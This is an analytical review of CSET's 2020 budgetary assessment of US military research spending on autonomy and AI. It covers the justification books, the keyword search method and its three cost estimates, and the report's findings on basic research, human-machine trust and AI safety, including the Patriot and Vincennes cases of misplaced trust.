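# CSET's 2020 Budgetary Assessment of US Military Investment in Autonomy and AI

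## What the report set out to measure and where its figures come from

*U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (2020), subtitled "A Budgetary Assessment", is a study of how much the US military puts into research on artificial intelligence and on machines that act with little human direction. Margarita Konaev, Husanjot Chahal, Ryan Fedasiuk, Tina Huang and Ilya Rahkovsky wrote it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, which published it in October 2020. They wrote for policymakers, including the members of Congress who oversee the Department of Defense. No single line in the defence budget collects all AI research. The money sits in hundreds of separate programs, and anyone who wants a total has to decide which of them count. The five authors searched the Pentagon's public research budget for fiscal year (FY) 2020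 and added up what they found. (The US government's fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and takes the name of the year in which it ends.)

The main finding of CSET's 2020 budgetary assessment is that total US military investment in autonomy and AI depends heavily on how one counts, so the report gives three estimates. More than two-thirds of the money for AI-related research paid for work that also related to autonomy, while less than a third of the autonomy money was AI-related. Spending on basic AI research was probably smaller than the program totals suggest. CSET also judged that trust between people and machines and the safety of AI systems got too little attention.

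The study is the first of a pair and covers only the technology. Its companion, "A Strategic Assessment" (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020), examines military capabilities such as speed and endurance, and strategic effects such as deterrence. It argues that AI's near-term dangers lie less in machines replacing people than in systems that underperform and inexperienced troops who misuse them. It also argues that any longer-term American advantage depends on AI that is robust, secure and trustworthy. The companion starts from the gaps identified in the budget study, so a misreading of the budget would carry over into its strategic analysis.

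Readers who saved an early copy of CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* need to download it again to have the updated version. The report's old address now has only a one-line update notice and a link to the current PDF. Readers can't tell from the notice whether the update corrected a typo or changed a table.

### The research budget and its justification books

The military pays to develop new systems from an account called research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E). For FY2020 the Pentagon requested $102.6 billion for RDT&E, plus $1.6 billion for overseas operations, according to the Department of Defense's *Financial Summary Tables* (2019). The department sorts this work into eight categories, coded 6.1 to 6.8, according to Sargent (2022), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service. CSET counted only the first three, which make up the science and technology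 (S&T) program: basic research, applied research and advanced technology development (which CSET calls "advanced research").

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2020) puts FY2020 funding for DARPA, which funds research for future military systems, at $3.46 billion. It also puts DARPA's share of science and technology (S&T) money at between 21% and 25% over two decades. Those figures imply an S&T program of between $14 billion and $16.5 billion, only about a seventh of the budget for research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E).

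The Department of Defense defines the three categories in *Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation Appropriations* (2012), a chapter of its financial rules. Basic research seeks understanding, with no particular product or process in view. One example is the Army's "ATR Research", a small automatic target recognition project that aimed to predict and explain the signatures of targets and their backgrounds. Applied research looks for ways to meet a recognised need but does not include developing a system. DARPA's *Information & Communications Technology* (2019) includes "Artificial Intelligence and Human-Machine Symbiosis", an applied research project aimed at machines that can understand speech, answer questions and act as partners to their operators. Advanced research builds subsystems into prototypes and tests them in the field or in simulation. The Army's Next Generation Combat Vehicle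 program does this with software meant to keep vehicles in formation without GPS.

Each service and agency explains its share of the budget request to Congress in a justification book, a public document describing its programs and their costs. The book has three tiers. The largest unit is the program element (PE), described in a form called Exhibit R-2. Each PE consists of projects, which have their own forms, called R-2A. The project form includes a list headed "Accomplishments/Planned Programs", and CSET calls the entries on that list components. This term can confuse readers who go from the study to the books, because the Pentagon uses "component" to mean a whole service or agency.

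DARPA's *Defense Research Sciences* (2019) shows how the tiers fit together. This PE holds six projects, among them Math and Computer Sciences. One component of that project is World Modelers, a program that builds models of regional and global systems to give early warning of crises such as drought and migration. In millions of dollars, the book gives these costs:

| | FY2018 | FY2019 | FY2020 | FY2021–FY2024 |
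|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in March 2019 | actual | enacted | requested | projected |
| PE: Defense Research Sciences | 403.4 | 422.7 | 432.3 | 1,620.7 |
| Project: Math and Computer Sciences | 174.7 | 188.6 | 220.8 | 895.9 |
| Component: World Modelers | 15.6 | 16.0 | 17.5 | none given |

The bottom row has a gap because the rules require component costs only for the previous year, the current year and the year of the request. CSET's component figures therefore run from FY2018 to FY2020, while its figures for projects and PEs can run to FY2024. Over all seven years the PE comes to $2.88 billion, which matches the $2.9 billion Konaev and colleagues report. This total is not directly comparable with a component total, because it includes unrelated work and covers four more years. Under the rules, the components should also add up to the cost of their project, but CSET found that some projects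 have no such breakdown, so a sum of components will tend to be too low.

"Actual" means the money available for the year after later adjustments, and none of the columns records money paid out. For example, DARPA's previous budget had $432.3 million for Defense Research Sciences in FY2018, but congressional cuts, a transfer to small-business research and other shifts reduced it to the $403.4 million in the table. The whole department's RDT&E budget for FY2018 was $92.2 billion, while outlays that year were $77.0 billion.

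The FY2020 column is the request that the president sent to Congress on 11 March 2019. Congress decided FY2020 funding ten months before CSET published, and the Association of American Universities' *Defense FY20 Funding Table* (2019) shows that DARPA requested $3.56 billion and received $3.46 billion. This 3% difference is small compared with the differences between CSET's three methods. The final FY2020 figures are in the FY2022 budget books, which list FY2020 as the "actual" year.

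### What the count leaves out

CSET used the budget books of the Army, Navy, Marines, Air Force and DARPA, which together contain 143 program elements, 674 projects and 2,312 components in the three science and technology (S&T) categories. The Marines have no research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E) appropriation of their own and no row in CSET's tables, so the Navy's figures presumably include their research.

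CSET's totals exclude procurement and all research and development funding after the S&T stage. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes categories 6.4, 6.5 and 6.7 as the application of existing knowledge to current or near-term needs, and 6.6 as management and support. (The Pentagon did not add 6.8, for software pilot programs, until its FY2021 request.) A drone that had reached the operational prototype stage by 2019 would add nothing to the totals, however much autonomy it had, and neither would the purchase of a finished one. The study covers only the early stages of development, so its figures do not represent total US military spending on AI.

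Some S&T work is also absent, because DARPA is only one of many defence-wide bodies that do research. The contents page of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2020 Budget Estimates* (2019) shows that the defence-wide books fill five volumes, and DARPA takes up only the first. The universities' table allows a rough estimate of the rest. The FY2020 request was $5.87 billion for defence-wide applied and advanced research, and $3.56 billion for all of DARPA, including basic research. At least $2.3 billion of S&T money therefore lay outside the books CSET searched, including $20.7 million for the PE described in the Missile Defense Agency's *Advanced Research* (2019). The totals do not show how much of the $2.3 billion was related to AI.

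A search like this one cannot cover classified work, because agencies must keep the budget books unclassified and send secret material to Congress separately.

CSET's count also excludes the two best-known military AI efforts of the time. The Pentagon set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to speed the adoption of AI across the services, and the Defense Information Systems Agency's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC)* (2019) requested $208.8 million for it under category 6.7. Project Maven uses computer vision to identify people, vehicles and weapons in drone video, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Algorithmic Warfare Cross Functional Team (AWCFT)* (2019) requested $221.2 million for it under category 6.6. Both efforts fall outside the agencies and the budget categories that CSET counted. Konaev and colleagues mention both in their introduction as part of the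 Pentagon's AI effort but don't state explicitly that their totals exclude them, so a reader could easily assume they are included.

The third and fourth digits of a PE number normally give the budget category, so 0601, 0602 and 0603 mark S&T work. The Joint AI Center's number, 0604532K, suggests category 6.4, but the program is listed under 6.7 on its form. Anyone repeating the exercise can more safely take the category from the form's heading than from the PE number.

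### Where autonomy ends and AI begins

CSET set out to count autonomy and AI separately, although neither researchers nor the national security community agree on a definition of either. Konaev and colleagues explain autonomy using a 2016 study by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The board contrasts autonomous systems with automated ones, which are "governed by prescriptive rules that permit no deviation". An autonomous system can independently develop and choose among courses of action, using its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation. By this definition, an autopilot that holds a fixed heading is automated, while a ground robot that finds its own way around a blocked road is autonomous. Real machines often combine the two, and Konaev and colleagues add that no system is truly autonomous, so people usually speak of autonomous functions.

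CSET's 2020 Budgetary Assessment uses the definition of AI in the Pentagon's 2018 strategy, "the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". The strategy's examples include recognising patterns and making predictions. It also counts the software behind autonomous physical systems as AI, so the definition partly overlaps with autonomy. The Defense Science Board calls AI the main intellectual foundation of autonomy.

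Other official definitions, which CSET gathers in an appendix, make AI and autonomy even harder to tell apart. The defence authorisation act for FY2019 gives five definitions of AI, the first being a system that performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight. DARPA defines autonomy as the ability to reach goals with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable environments. It would be hard to write a search that picked up one without the other. Yet the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does not deal with AI, so the department clearly sees some difference between them.

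CSET drew up one list of search terms for autonomy and another for AI, and allowed a program to count under both. This shows where the two fields overlap, though the overlap depends on which terms are on each list.

### How far the books can be trusted

Konaev and colleagues chose the justification books because they regard them as the most reliable and consistent open source on this spending. The books also show what the Pentagon itself considers worth paying for, and in which settings and for which tasks it hopes to use the technology. That seems a fair case, and there is a further point in its favour. The rules have agencies submit every PE in a standard layout with a machine-readable file attached, so another team can run the same search on a later year's books. (The Department of Defense now lists a September 2022 edition of the rules, which is the one to check for recent budgets.)

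The authors say the descriptions are too thin to show what a program does technically. Each service also writes in its own style, and some budget books give more detail than others. Interest in AI was high, and program managers may have added "AI" or similar words to descriptions of programs where AI plays little part. The authors don't estimate how common this was. The rules do tell agencies to include specific technology terms from the annual budget guidance when they describe S&T work. Component descriptions are optional, and a keyword search has very little to find in a component without one. The search can therefore both overcount and undercount, as the authors acknowledge.

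CSET's assessment does not discuss the problem of work moving between budget lines. The U.S. Army's *Computer and Software Technology* (2019) shows a computing project with $14.9 million in FY2019 and nothing in FY2020. The work continued, but the Army was reorganising its science and technology accounts and moved the project into newer program elements, including the combat vehicle program's AI and machine learning project, which CSET presents as a leading example of military AI research. Someone who looked only at the new project would mistake part of that transfer for growth. There is a similar doubt about "ATR Research", which CSET lists among current initiatives. In the U.S. Army's *Defense Research Sciences* (2019), its funding drops from $2.1 million in FY2019 to zero in FY2020 and stays there.

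Konaev and colleagues say they are "moderately confident" in their estimates and advise readers to treat the figures more as a sign of priorities than as sums of money. This advice suits the problem of added keywords. When a manager adds "AI" to a description to please the leadership, the dollar figure becomes less reliable, but the word is still decent evidence of what the leadership wants.

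## How the research was identified and its cost added up

Konaev and colleagues searched the description of every program element (PE), project and component for terms from their two keyword lists, one for AI and one for autonomy. They counted an item as related to a topic if its description contained a term from that topic's list.

### The two keyword lists

The team wrote the autonomy list for this study. They consulted earlier work on military autonomy and AI, then repeatedly revised the list against the program descriptions until it covered the different ways each service writes about its research. The list has 39 terms and leans towards uncrewed vehicles and people working with machines, which the authors say matches the language of the FY2020 and FY2021 defence budgets. It includes "unmanned", "swarm" and "optionally manned", phrases such as "human-machine teaming" and "human-on-the-loop",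 and some very general words, including "algorithm", "automatic" and "predictive".

CSET compiled the AI list in early 2019 for a different project, to find AI papers in databases of research publications. *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text* (Dunham, Melot and Murdick, 2020) published the 100 terms, and Konaev's team used all of them except "self driving car". Some terms name whole fields ("machine learning", "computer vision"), some name methods ("random forest", "support vector machine") and others name uses ("speech recognition", "machine translation"). An asterisk stands for any run of characters, so "fac* recognition" finds both "face recognition" and "facial recognition".

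*Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) explains how CSET chose the terms. CSET began with obvious phrases such as "artificial intelligence", searched for papers that used them, and kept other terms from those papers that tended to appear in relevant work. The 2023 study also tested a version of the list with 104 English terms. Four of the five added terms, such as "convolutional neural network", contain a shorter phrase already on the list, so the results apply almost directly to the 99 terms. In a set of preprints labelled by experts, 79% of the papers the search found were AI papers, and it found 62% of all the AI papers in the set. It found only half of the papers from 13 leading AI conferences.

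Those rates may not hold for budget books, which program managers write for Congress rather than for specialists. Konaev and colleagues mention robustness checks but give no error rate for budget text. Anyone repeating the exercise could estimate one fairly easily by classifying a random sample of components by hand and comparing the results with the search's.

The autonomy list probably matches too many projects. Schoeberl and colleagues warn that a general term like "algorithm" tends to bring in papers that are not specifically about AI, and the same problem should arise with autonomy. A radar project that develops a signal-processing algorithm would count as autonomy-related even if a person operated the radar throughout.

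The AI list is more specific and has different problems. As published, it contains "artificial intelligence" but not "AI", so a description that used only "AI/ML" would not match. It also lacks newer terms, such as "large language model", that a search of a recent budget would need.

A different keyword list could change the result. *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking* (Murdick, Dunham and Melot, 2020) compared a CSET keyword search of scientific articles with a method from the publisher Elsevier that uses machine learning to weight keywords, and with a language model trained on experts' labels. The three methods agreed on only 19% of the articles that at least one of them identified as AI. Agreement might be higher or lower for budget text. But all three of CSET's cost estimates use the same two lists, so the spread between them doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of lists.

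### What the search found

About a third of the units matched the autonomy list, and about a tenth matched the AI list:

| | All units | Autonomy-related | AI-related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program elements | 143 | 44 (31%) | 13 (9%) |
| Projects | 674 | 201 (30%) | 62 (9%) |
| Components | 2,312 | 789 (34%) | 287 (12%) |

Each tier has its own description, so a match at one tier does not guarantee a match at the next. The Air Force's University Research Initiatives, a PE that funds basic research in many fields, lists AI among its topics, alongside nanotechnology and sensor networks. The PE and its only project both count as AI-related, but none of its six components contains an AI term.

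Terms from the autonomy list can also appear in a component of a program element but not in the program element's own description. The U.S. Navy's *Force Protection Applied Res* (2019) covers research on protecting ships, aircraft and other platforms. Neither its description nor that of its main project contains a term from the list, but one of its components, Aircraft Technology, uses "autonomous" in a phrase about controlling air vehicles and "unmanned" in a phrase about airframes.

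Anyone repeating the search has to decide whether to search each component's plans for the year as well as its description. Konaev and colleagues say they searched descriptions but don't specify whether that included the plans. In the same Navy form, another component, on protecting the fleet from undersea threats, has no autonomy term in its description, but its plans mention detecting small unmanned aerial vehicles. Searching the plans would find more real autonomy research, but it would also add cases like this one, where the drones are what the Navy wants to detect.

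### Three ways to add up the cost

The component-level estimate is the sum of the costs of all matching components. Konaev and colleagues consider it much closer to actual investment than a sum of program elements, but probably too low because some projects have no component breakdown. It can also include spending on unrelated research. Aircraft Technology, for example, cost $109.4 million from FY2018 to FY2020, and much of that work concerned engines, structures and materials. The estimate includes the full amount because a keyword search cannot separate the autonomy research from the rest.

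The PE-level estimate adds up the full cost of every program element (PE) whose own description contains a keyword. It overcounts because these PEs usually pay for unrelated work as well. It also undercounts because it leaves out matching projects and components in PEs whose own descriptions have no keyword.

The maximum estimate adds together the full cost of matching program elements (PEs), the full cost of matching projects in other PEs, and the cost of matching components in the remaining projects. This method counts each dollar once, at the highest tier that matches.

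An invented budget with three PEs shows the difference. Costs are in millions of dollars, and the table leaves out components that do not match.

| Unit | Cost | Match? | Component-level | PE-level | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE A | 100 | yes | | 100 | 100 |
| Project A1 | 100 | no | | | |
| Component A1a | 30 | yes | 30 | | |
| PE B | 80 | no | | | |
| Project B1 | 50 | yes | | | 50 |
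| Component B1a | 20 | yes | 20 | | |
| Project B2 | 30 | no | | | |
| Component B2a | 10 | yes | 10 | | 10 |
| PE C | 40 | no | | | |
| Project C1 (no components listed) | 40 | yes | | | 40 |
| **Total** | | | **60** | **100** | **200** |

The component-level estimate leaves out Project C1 entirely. The PE-level estimate leaves out everything in B and C but includes $70 million of other work in A. Adding up every matching unit would give $250 million, but this would count $50 million twice, because Component A1a is already part of PE A and Component B1a is part of Project B1.

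The written rule is slightly ambiguous about components like A1a, which match but belong to a non-matching project within a matching PE. Taken literally, the rule adds all matching components from non-matching projects, which would count A1a's $30 million twice. The Navy's figures show that the team did not do this. The Navy's only AI-related PE cost $1,417 million, and all its AI-related components together cost $2,465 million. Eight of that PE's 15 components match but neither of its two projects does, so those eight are in the same position as A1a. Counting them twice would have pushed the Navy's maximum to at least $3,882 million, but the published figure is $3,655 million.

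"Maximum" is a slightly misleading name for the highest total that these keyword lists can produce from these books. The total leaves out research that managers described in other words, so actual spending could in principle be higher.

### The totals

These are the published estimates for FY2018 to FY2020 combined, in millions of dollars. The totals are calculated from the service and DARPA figures, and the research category figures add up to the same totals to within $1 million.

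| | Autonomy: component | Autonomy: PE | Autonomy: maximum | AI: component | AI: PE | AI: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 2,873 | 3,982 | 5,735 | 1,194 | 896 | 2,227 |
| Navy | 4,866 | 1,885 | 5,345 | 2,465 | 1,417 | 3,655 |
| Air Force | 2,861 | 1,026 | 3,918 | 642 | 481 | 1,482 |
| DARPA | 4,938 | 7,437 | 8,446 | 1,586 | 3,110 | 4,200 |
| **Total (calculated)** | **15,538** | **14,330** | **23,444** | **5,887** | **5,904** | **11,564** |
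| Basic research | 3,080 | 2,676 | 4,075 | 1,727 | 3,157 | 3,880 |
| Applied research | 7,320 | 7,066 | 10,931 | 2,878 | 2,547 | 5,587 |
| Advanced research | 5,139 | 4,589 | 8,438 | 1,281 | 201 | 2,098 |

AI comes to about $5.9 billion by component, $5.9 billion by program element (PE) and $11.6 billion at most. The corresponding figures for autonomy are $15.5 billion, $14.3 billion and $23.4 billion. Adding the AI and autonomy totals together would double-count the cost of the 198 components that match both lists.

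These sums cover three years of spending. For FY2020 alone, the appendix figures for AI add up to $2.0 billion at the PE level and $4.1 billion at most. The maximum falls by more than a fifth in FY2021, to $3.2 billion, probably because the budget books give no component costs after FY2020, so part of the maximum is missing from the total. The PE-level figure rises slightly that year, so the fall is unlikely to be a planned cut.

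The autonomy maximum is about $7.8 billion a year, roughly half of the military's science and technology program. It's hard to believe that half of all early-stage defence research was about autonomy. The general words on the list and the counting of whole PEs probably both inflate the figure.

### Why the methods disagree

The Navy's autonomy research totals $4,866 million when counted by component but only $1,885 million when counted by program element (PE). The Navy has 108 autonomy-related components and only two such PEs. Its PE descriptions tend to state a broad purpose, as in the force protection program, and the technical terms appear further down. The Air Force shows the same pattern.

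The Navy's autonomy-related components cost an average of $45 million each over the three years, compared with less than $7 million for the Army's. Counting a Navy component because its description mentions "unmanned" in passing therefore adds about seven times as much money as counting an Army component for the same reason, so the Navy's component total is more exposed to overcounting.

DARPA's autonomy estimate, by contrast, is higher by program element (PE), at $7,437 million, than by component, at $4,938 million. Its eight matching PEs are large and varied, so the PE-level estimate includes a lot of research that has no autonomy term in its own description. DARPA's maximum of $8,446 million is almost four-fifths of what the entire agency would receive over three years at the level of its FY2020 request. Konaev and colleagues suggest that some of these discrepancies may arise because the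 services and DARPA divide money differently among the three tiers.

The two AI totals are both $5.9 billion by coincidence, so the match is not independent confirmation of either figure. Going from the PE level to the component level lowers basic research by $1,430 million, but raises applied research by $331 million and advanced research by $1,080 million, which offsets the decrease almost exactly.

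Three PEs account for all of the $3,157 million in basic research at the PE level: the Air Force's University Research Initiatives and two separate programs called Defense Research Sciences, one at DARPA and one in the Navy. The Navy's own budget form for Defense Research Sciences gives its costs as $448.1 million, $499.1 million and $470.0 million. Those add up to $1,417 million, the Navy's entire PE-level total for AI. The three PEs compare as follows over FY2018 to FY2020, in millions of dollars:

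| Basic research PE | Full cost | AI-related components | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy, Defense Research Sciences | 1,417 | 846 | 60% |
| DARPA, Defense Research Sciences | 1,258 | 483 | 38% |
| Air Force, University Research Initiatives | 481 | 0 | 0% |

Konaev and colleagues make a similar comparison, but they compare seven years of PE costs with three years of component costs, which makes the gap look wider than it is. Over the same three years, AI-related components make up about 42% of the cost of these PEs. This share is uncertain because the Air Force program probably funded some AI research that its component descriptions don't mention. The other $398 million of the component-level total for basic research comes from PEs that don't match the AI list.

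Searching PE descriptions misses most of the AI funding in advanced research. Only two advanced research PEs match the AI list, and they cost $201 million. The 58 matching components cost $1,281 million, so most of that money must be in PEs whose descriptions contain no AI term. This is plausible because a PE description at that stage is more likely to mention a vehicle or an aircraft than the software inside it.

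Konaev and colleagues advise reading the estimates as a sign of priorities, which is sensible as long as the ranking in question holds under all three methods. Under all three, each of the three services and DARPA put more into autonomy than into AI, and the Air Force has the smallest AI total. Other rankings depend on the method. The Navy is the largest funder of AI research in the component-level estimate, while DARPA is the largest in the other two. Basic research is the largest AI category at the PE level, but applied research is the largest in the component-level and maximum estimates.

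## How to judge the gaps the report found

Konaev and colleagues conclude that four subjects were getting too little attention: AI unrelated to autonomy, basic AI research, trust between people and machines, and the safety and security of AI systems. Budget figures can show how much money a subject receives, but judging that amount too small requires a standard of comparison, which they rarely give. Their evidence also varies in strength. They give dollar totals for basic research, but for safety they rely on a manual reading and publish no count.

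### AI unrelated to autonomy

Most of the AI research that Konaev and colleagues found also matched their autonomy list. The table gives the overlap by component. Its last column gives the share of AI money for FY2018 to FY2020, with the total calculated from the other rows.

| | AI-related components | Also autonomy-related | Share of AI money also autonomy-related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 155 | 100 (65%) | 48% |
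| Navy | 49 | 31 (63%) | 67% |
| Air Force | 33 | 33 (100%) | 100% |
| DARPA | 50 | 34 (68%) | 70% |
| **Total** | **287** | **198 (69%)** | **68%** |

About $4.0 billion of the $5.9 billion matched both lists. The remaining $1.9 billion was about 11% of all the money that matched either list. The Budgetary Assessment infers that much of the military's AI research served uncrewed vehicles, and it raises concern about a shortage of other AI work, such as software for cyber defence.

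Part of this overlap comes from the search terms. Seven of the AI terms contain a word from the autonomy list: "autonomous navigation", "autonomous system", "autonomous vehicle", "classification algorithm", "evolutionary algorithm", "gradient algorithm" and "human robot". Any description with one of these terms counts under both. The general words "algorithm", "automatic" and "predictive" probably cause more of the overlap. If the search also caught plurals, a project that used "machine learning algorithms" to find intruders on a network would count as autonomy-related, even though the authors thought this kind of work was scarce. One of their examples of information processing, an Air Force project that combines data from different sensors, has "algorithms" in its description and doesn't depend on a vehicle.

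The overlap is still larger than chance would produce. Of the 2,025 components with no AI term, 591 (29%) match the autonomy list. At that rate, about 84 of the 287 AI components would match it, but 198 do. The excess could reflect a real link between the two fields or just a shared vocabulary, and keyword counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

The complete overlap between the Air Force's AI and autonomy components may come from the wording of their descriptions. All 33 of its AI components match the autonomy list, but only four of its seven AI projects do, and its one AI program element does not. A habit of mentioning algorithms in component descriptions would explain this pattern at least as well as a decision to fund AI only for autonomy.

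An autonomy match also doesn't show that a component involves vehicles. Konaev and colleagues distinguish "autonomy at rest", which is software, from "autonomy in motion", which includes robots and vehicles, and a match can mean either. They don't report how many AI components mention a vehicle. They say that spending on AI unrelated to autonomy is probably smaller than it appears. But the search included general words, so some of the $4.0 billion counted as related to autonomy probably paid for AI that had little to do with it. The $1.9 billion counted as unrelated is therefore more likely to be too low. Rerunning the search without the general words, and then with the vehicle terms alone, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

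The pattern also varies across the budget. More than half of the Army's AI money, and 56% of the AI money in advanced research, had no autonomy match.

The Budgetary Assessment recommends that the Pentagon publish clearer figures on the overlap between autonomy and AI, and work with national laboratories and university-affiliated research centres to map AI research outside autonomy and look for opportunities to invest. This advice is modest enough to be reasonable despite these doubts, since it makes sense to map the field before moving any money when the size of the gap is so uncertain.

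### Basic AI research

Basic AI research may be less well funded than it first appears. Konaev and colleagues put its funding at between $7.4 billion and $9.1 billion for FY2018 to FY2024, using the PE-level and maximum estimates. But about 80% of the higher figure is the full cost of the three broad science programs at DARPA, the Navy and the Air Force, and AI-related components made up only about 42% of those programs' cost from FY2018 to FY2020.

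CSET's Budgetary Assessment concludes that actual spending was "likely much smaller than initial estimates indicate". Those estimates are the report's own, so this is a finding about how far one method overstates the total, and it doesn't show that the military spent too little.

One possible standard is the share of all military science and technology (S&T) money that goes to basic research. That share was about 16% in both FY2018 and FY2019, the first two of the three years in CSET's count, based on budget totals in the Department of Defense's *FY 2020 President's Budget* (2019). By component, basic research received 29% of military AI money, almost twice the share for S&T overall.

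That result would hold even if many of the matches were false. The AI share would fall to 16% only if more than half of the $1,727 million in basic AI research were false matches and none of the applied and advanced components were. The basic research figure is likely somewhat inflated, because CSET drew its AI terms from research papers, and descriptions of basic research probably read more like papers than descriptions of later stages do. But the component count also leaves out any AI research that the Air Force's university program funded.

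Even if fundamental research gets a healthy share of the funding, the amount can still be too small. The component figures come to about $576 million a year, and the Budgetary Assessment calls for enough fundamental research to produce breakthroughs that rivals can't quickly match. It doesn't estimate how much that would take, or compare the amount with what companies and civilian agencies spend. It cites earlier CSET work suggesting that China's public AI spending concentrated on applied research and experimental development. This supports investing more as a way to get ahead, but it weakens any suggestion that the United States was falling behind China in basic research. Here too, the assessment recommends clearer figures.

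There is more reason for concern now than in 2020, at least about basic research across all fields. The figures for FY2025 onwards come from the *Overview* (2026) of the FY2027 request, published by the Department of War, as the Pentagon is now called. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and the shares are calculated.

| | FY2018 | FY2019 | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
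| Basic research | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| All S&T | 14.6 | 15.7 | 18.7 | 27.8 | 25.7 |
| Basic share | 16% | 16% | 14% | 9% | 8% |

The request would leave basic research 22% below its FY2025 level before adjusting for inflation. Its share falls more steeply because advanced research grew from $9.8 billion to $17.5 billion in one year. The totals for FY2026 and FY2027 also include mandatory funding, which comes through a separate reconciliation law instead of the yearly appropriations bill.

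The Department of War gives two reasons for the drop in total S&T funding between FY2026 and FY2027. It moved $1.5 billion out of research it considers underperforming or not specific to defence, and $6.2 billion of mandatory money in FY2026 let it start some work early. Neither reason is specifically about basic research.

These totals don't separate AI from other sciences, so funding for basic AI research may have followed a different trend. Defense One's *Defense Department budget request goes hard on AI, autonomy* (2025) lists basic AI research among the big investments in the previous year's request. The FY2027 figure also isn't final. Congress was still negotiating in late 2026, with a stopgap funding law due to expire on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

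### Trust between people and machines

The evidence on trust is a count of the components that mention that one word. Konaev and colleagues found it in 18 of the 789 autonomy-related components (2.3%) and 11 of the 287 AI-related ones (3.8%). They thought this was too few because the services planned for people and machines to work closely together in tasks from driving to targeting.

The percentages exaggerate the problem. Many of the 789 components involved no human teammate, so there was no reason for their descriptions to mention trust. A better measure would be the share of research on human-machine teams that deals with trust, but the authors decided that any keyword search for that research would miss much of it. Counting components also gives a small study the same weight as a large program.

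The word "trust" is also a poor marker of research on the subject. In *Trusted Partners*, CSET's follow-up study, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) acknowledge in a footnote that words such as "assurance", "reliability" and "explainability" also signal research related to trust, although they don't treat them as synonyms. They suggest that defence researchers prefer to build such features into machines because trust is hard to measure. Academic research had also paid more attention to older automation than to AI. This points to a narrower gap, in research on how people come to trust a machine, which fits the word count better than the idea that the military ignored trust altogether. Even there, the Air Force had at least one effort to measure what affects airmen's trust in autonomous systems.

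There is better evidence that trust matters. People can trust a machine too little or too much, and researchers call trust "calibrated" when it matches what the machine can do in the situation at hand. Algorithms generally beat people at forecasting, yet people tend to prefer human forecasts and quickly lose confidence in an algorithm after it makes a mistake. The opposite error, relying on a machine too much, is called automation bias. *Trusted Partners* describes a flight simulator experiment in which 25 pilots missed 55% of the automation failures. After a false engine fire alert, every pilot shut the engine down, although the other engine readings were normal.

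CSET's main military example is the Patriot, an Army air defence system that shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Konaev and colleagues recount the second case in *Trusted Partners*. The system mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the crew to bring the launchers to ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired seconds later and killed the pilot.

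In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a later CSET study, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) trace the Patriot shootdowns to doctrine, training and design. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default against ballistic missiles, training relied on rote drills, and crews had come to trust the Patriot after its success in the 1991 Gulf War. In some incidents a person approved firing on a misidentified target, so human approval was not enough to prevent the shootdowns. Breaking Defense reported that the F/A-18 was shot down even after the Army had introduced measures to put people firmly in control.

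The crews' trust in the system was especially dangerous because so many friendly aircraft were flying. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* gives Defense Science Board figures of nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot batteries might have had to counter and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days of combat. If the system recognised all nine missiles but mistook one sortie in every 4,500 for a missile, it would raise about nine false alarms, and about half of its missile warnings would be wrong. The same system could deserve a crew's trust in a war with fewer friendly flights for each missile.

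More human judgement doesn't remove the danger. Kahn and colleagues compare the Patriot with Aegis, a Navy air defence system with similar automatic functions, whose crews learn to rely more on their own decisions. In 1988 the crew of an Aegis ship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, under extreme stress, reported a military aircraft descending.

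*Machine Failing* (2024), whose four case studies include the 2003 Patriot case, puts less weight on trust as a cause and blames flaws in how the military buys and develops software. It also describes an earlier failure in which a Patriot tracked missiles less precisely after running for too long. Specialists had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer that long without a restart. Money for better doctrine, training and software contracts would mostly come from outside the S&T program, so more research on trust could be only part of the remedy.

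Experiments also give some support to the engineering approach. *Trusted Partners* describes one set of simulated military exercises in which participants worked with a robotic mule that accompanied an infantry squad. They understood the robot best when it displayed its intentions, reasoning and likely results, but even with this information, they trusted it less when it made mistakes. Research that makes machines more reliable may therefore increase trust more than research on explanations. The Patriot case shows the limit of that approach, since a good record can lead people to stop checking the machine.

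Konaev and colleagues recommend more multidisciplinary research, under operational conditions, on what drives trust. This is sound because researchers had done most of the existing work in laboratories. They also suggest that the Pentagon consider making trust a consistent theme across its programs on human-machine collaboration. This is riskier because program managers could comply by adding the word to their program descriptions. If CSET then repeated its count, it would show an improvement even if the research hadn't changed.

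### Safety and security

The finding on safety is the hardest to check. Konaev and colleagues read the descriptions of the programs that matched their lists and judged that most didn't mention features such as robustness, reliability or explainability. They didn't publish a count because words like "robust", "resilient" and "security" are so common in military writing that a keyword search would return many false matches.

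That is a good reason not to use keywords, but it doesn't explain why the paper gives no count. The team had already done the reading, and only 878 different components matched either list. They could have recorded a yes or no for each, or for a random sample of 200, and published the results with their criteria. Without those results, "most" could mean 55% or 95%.

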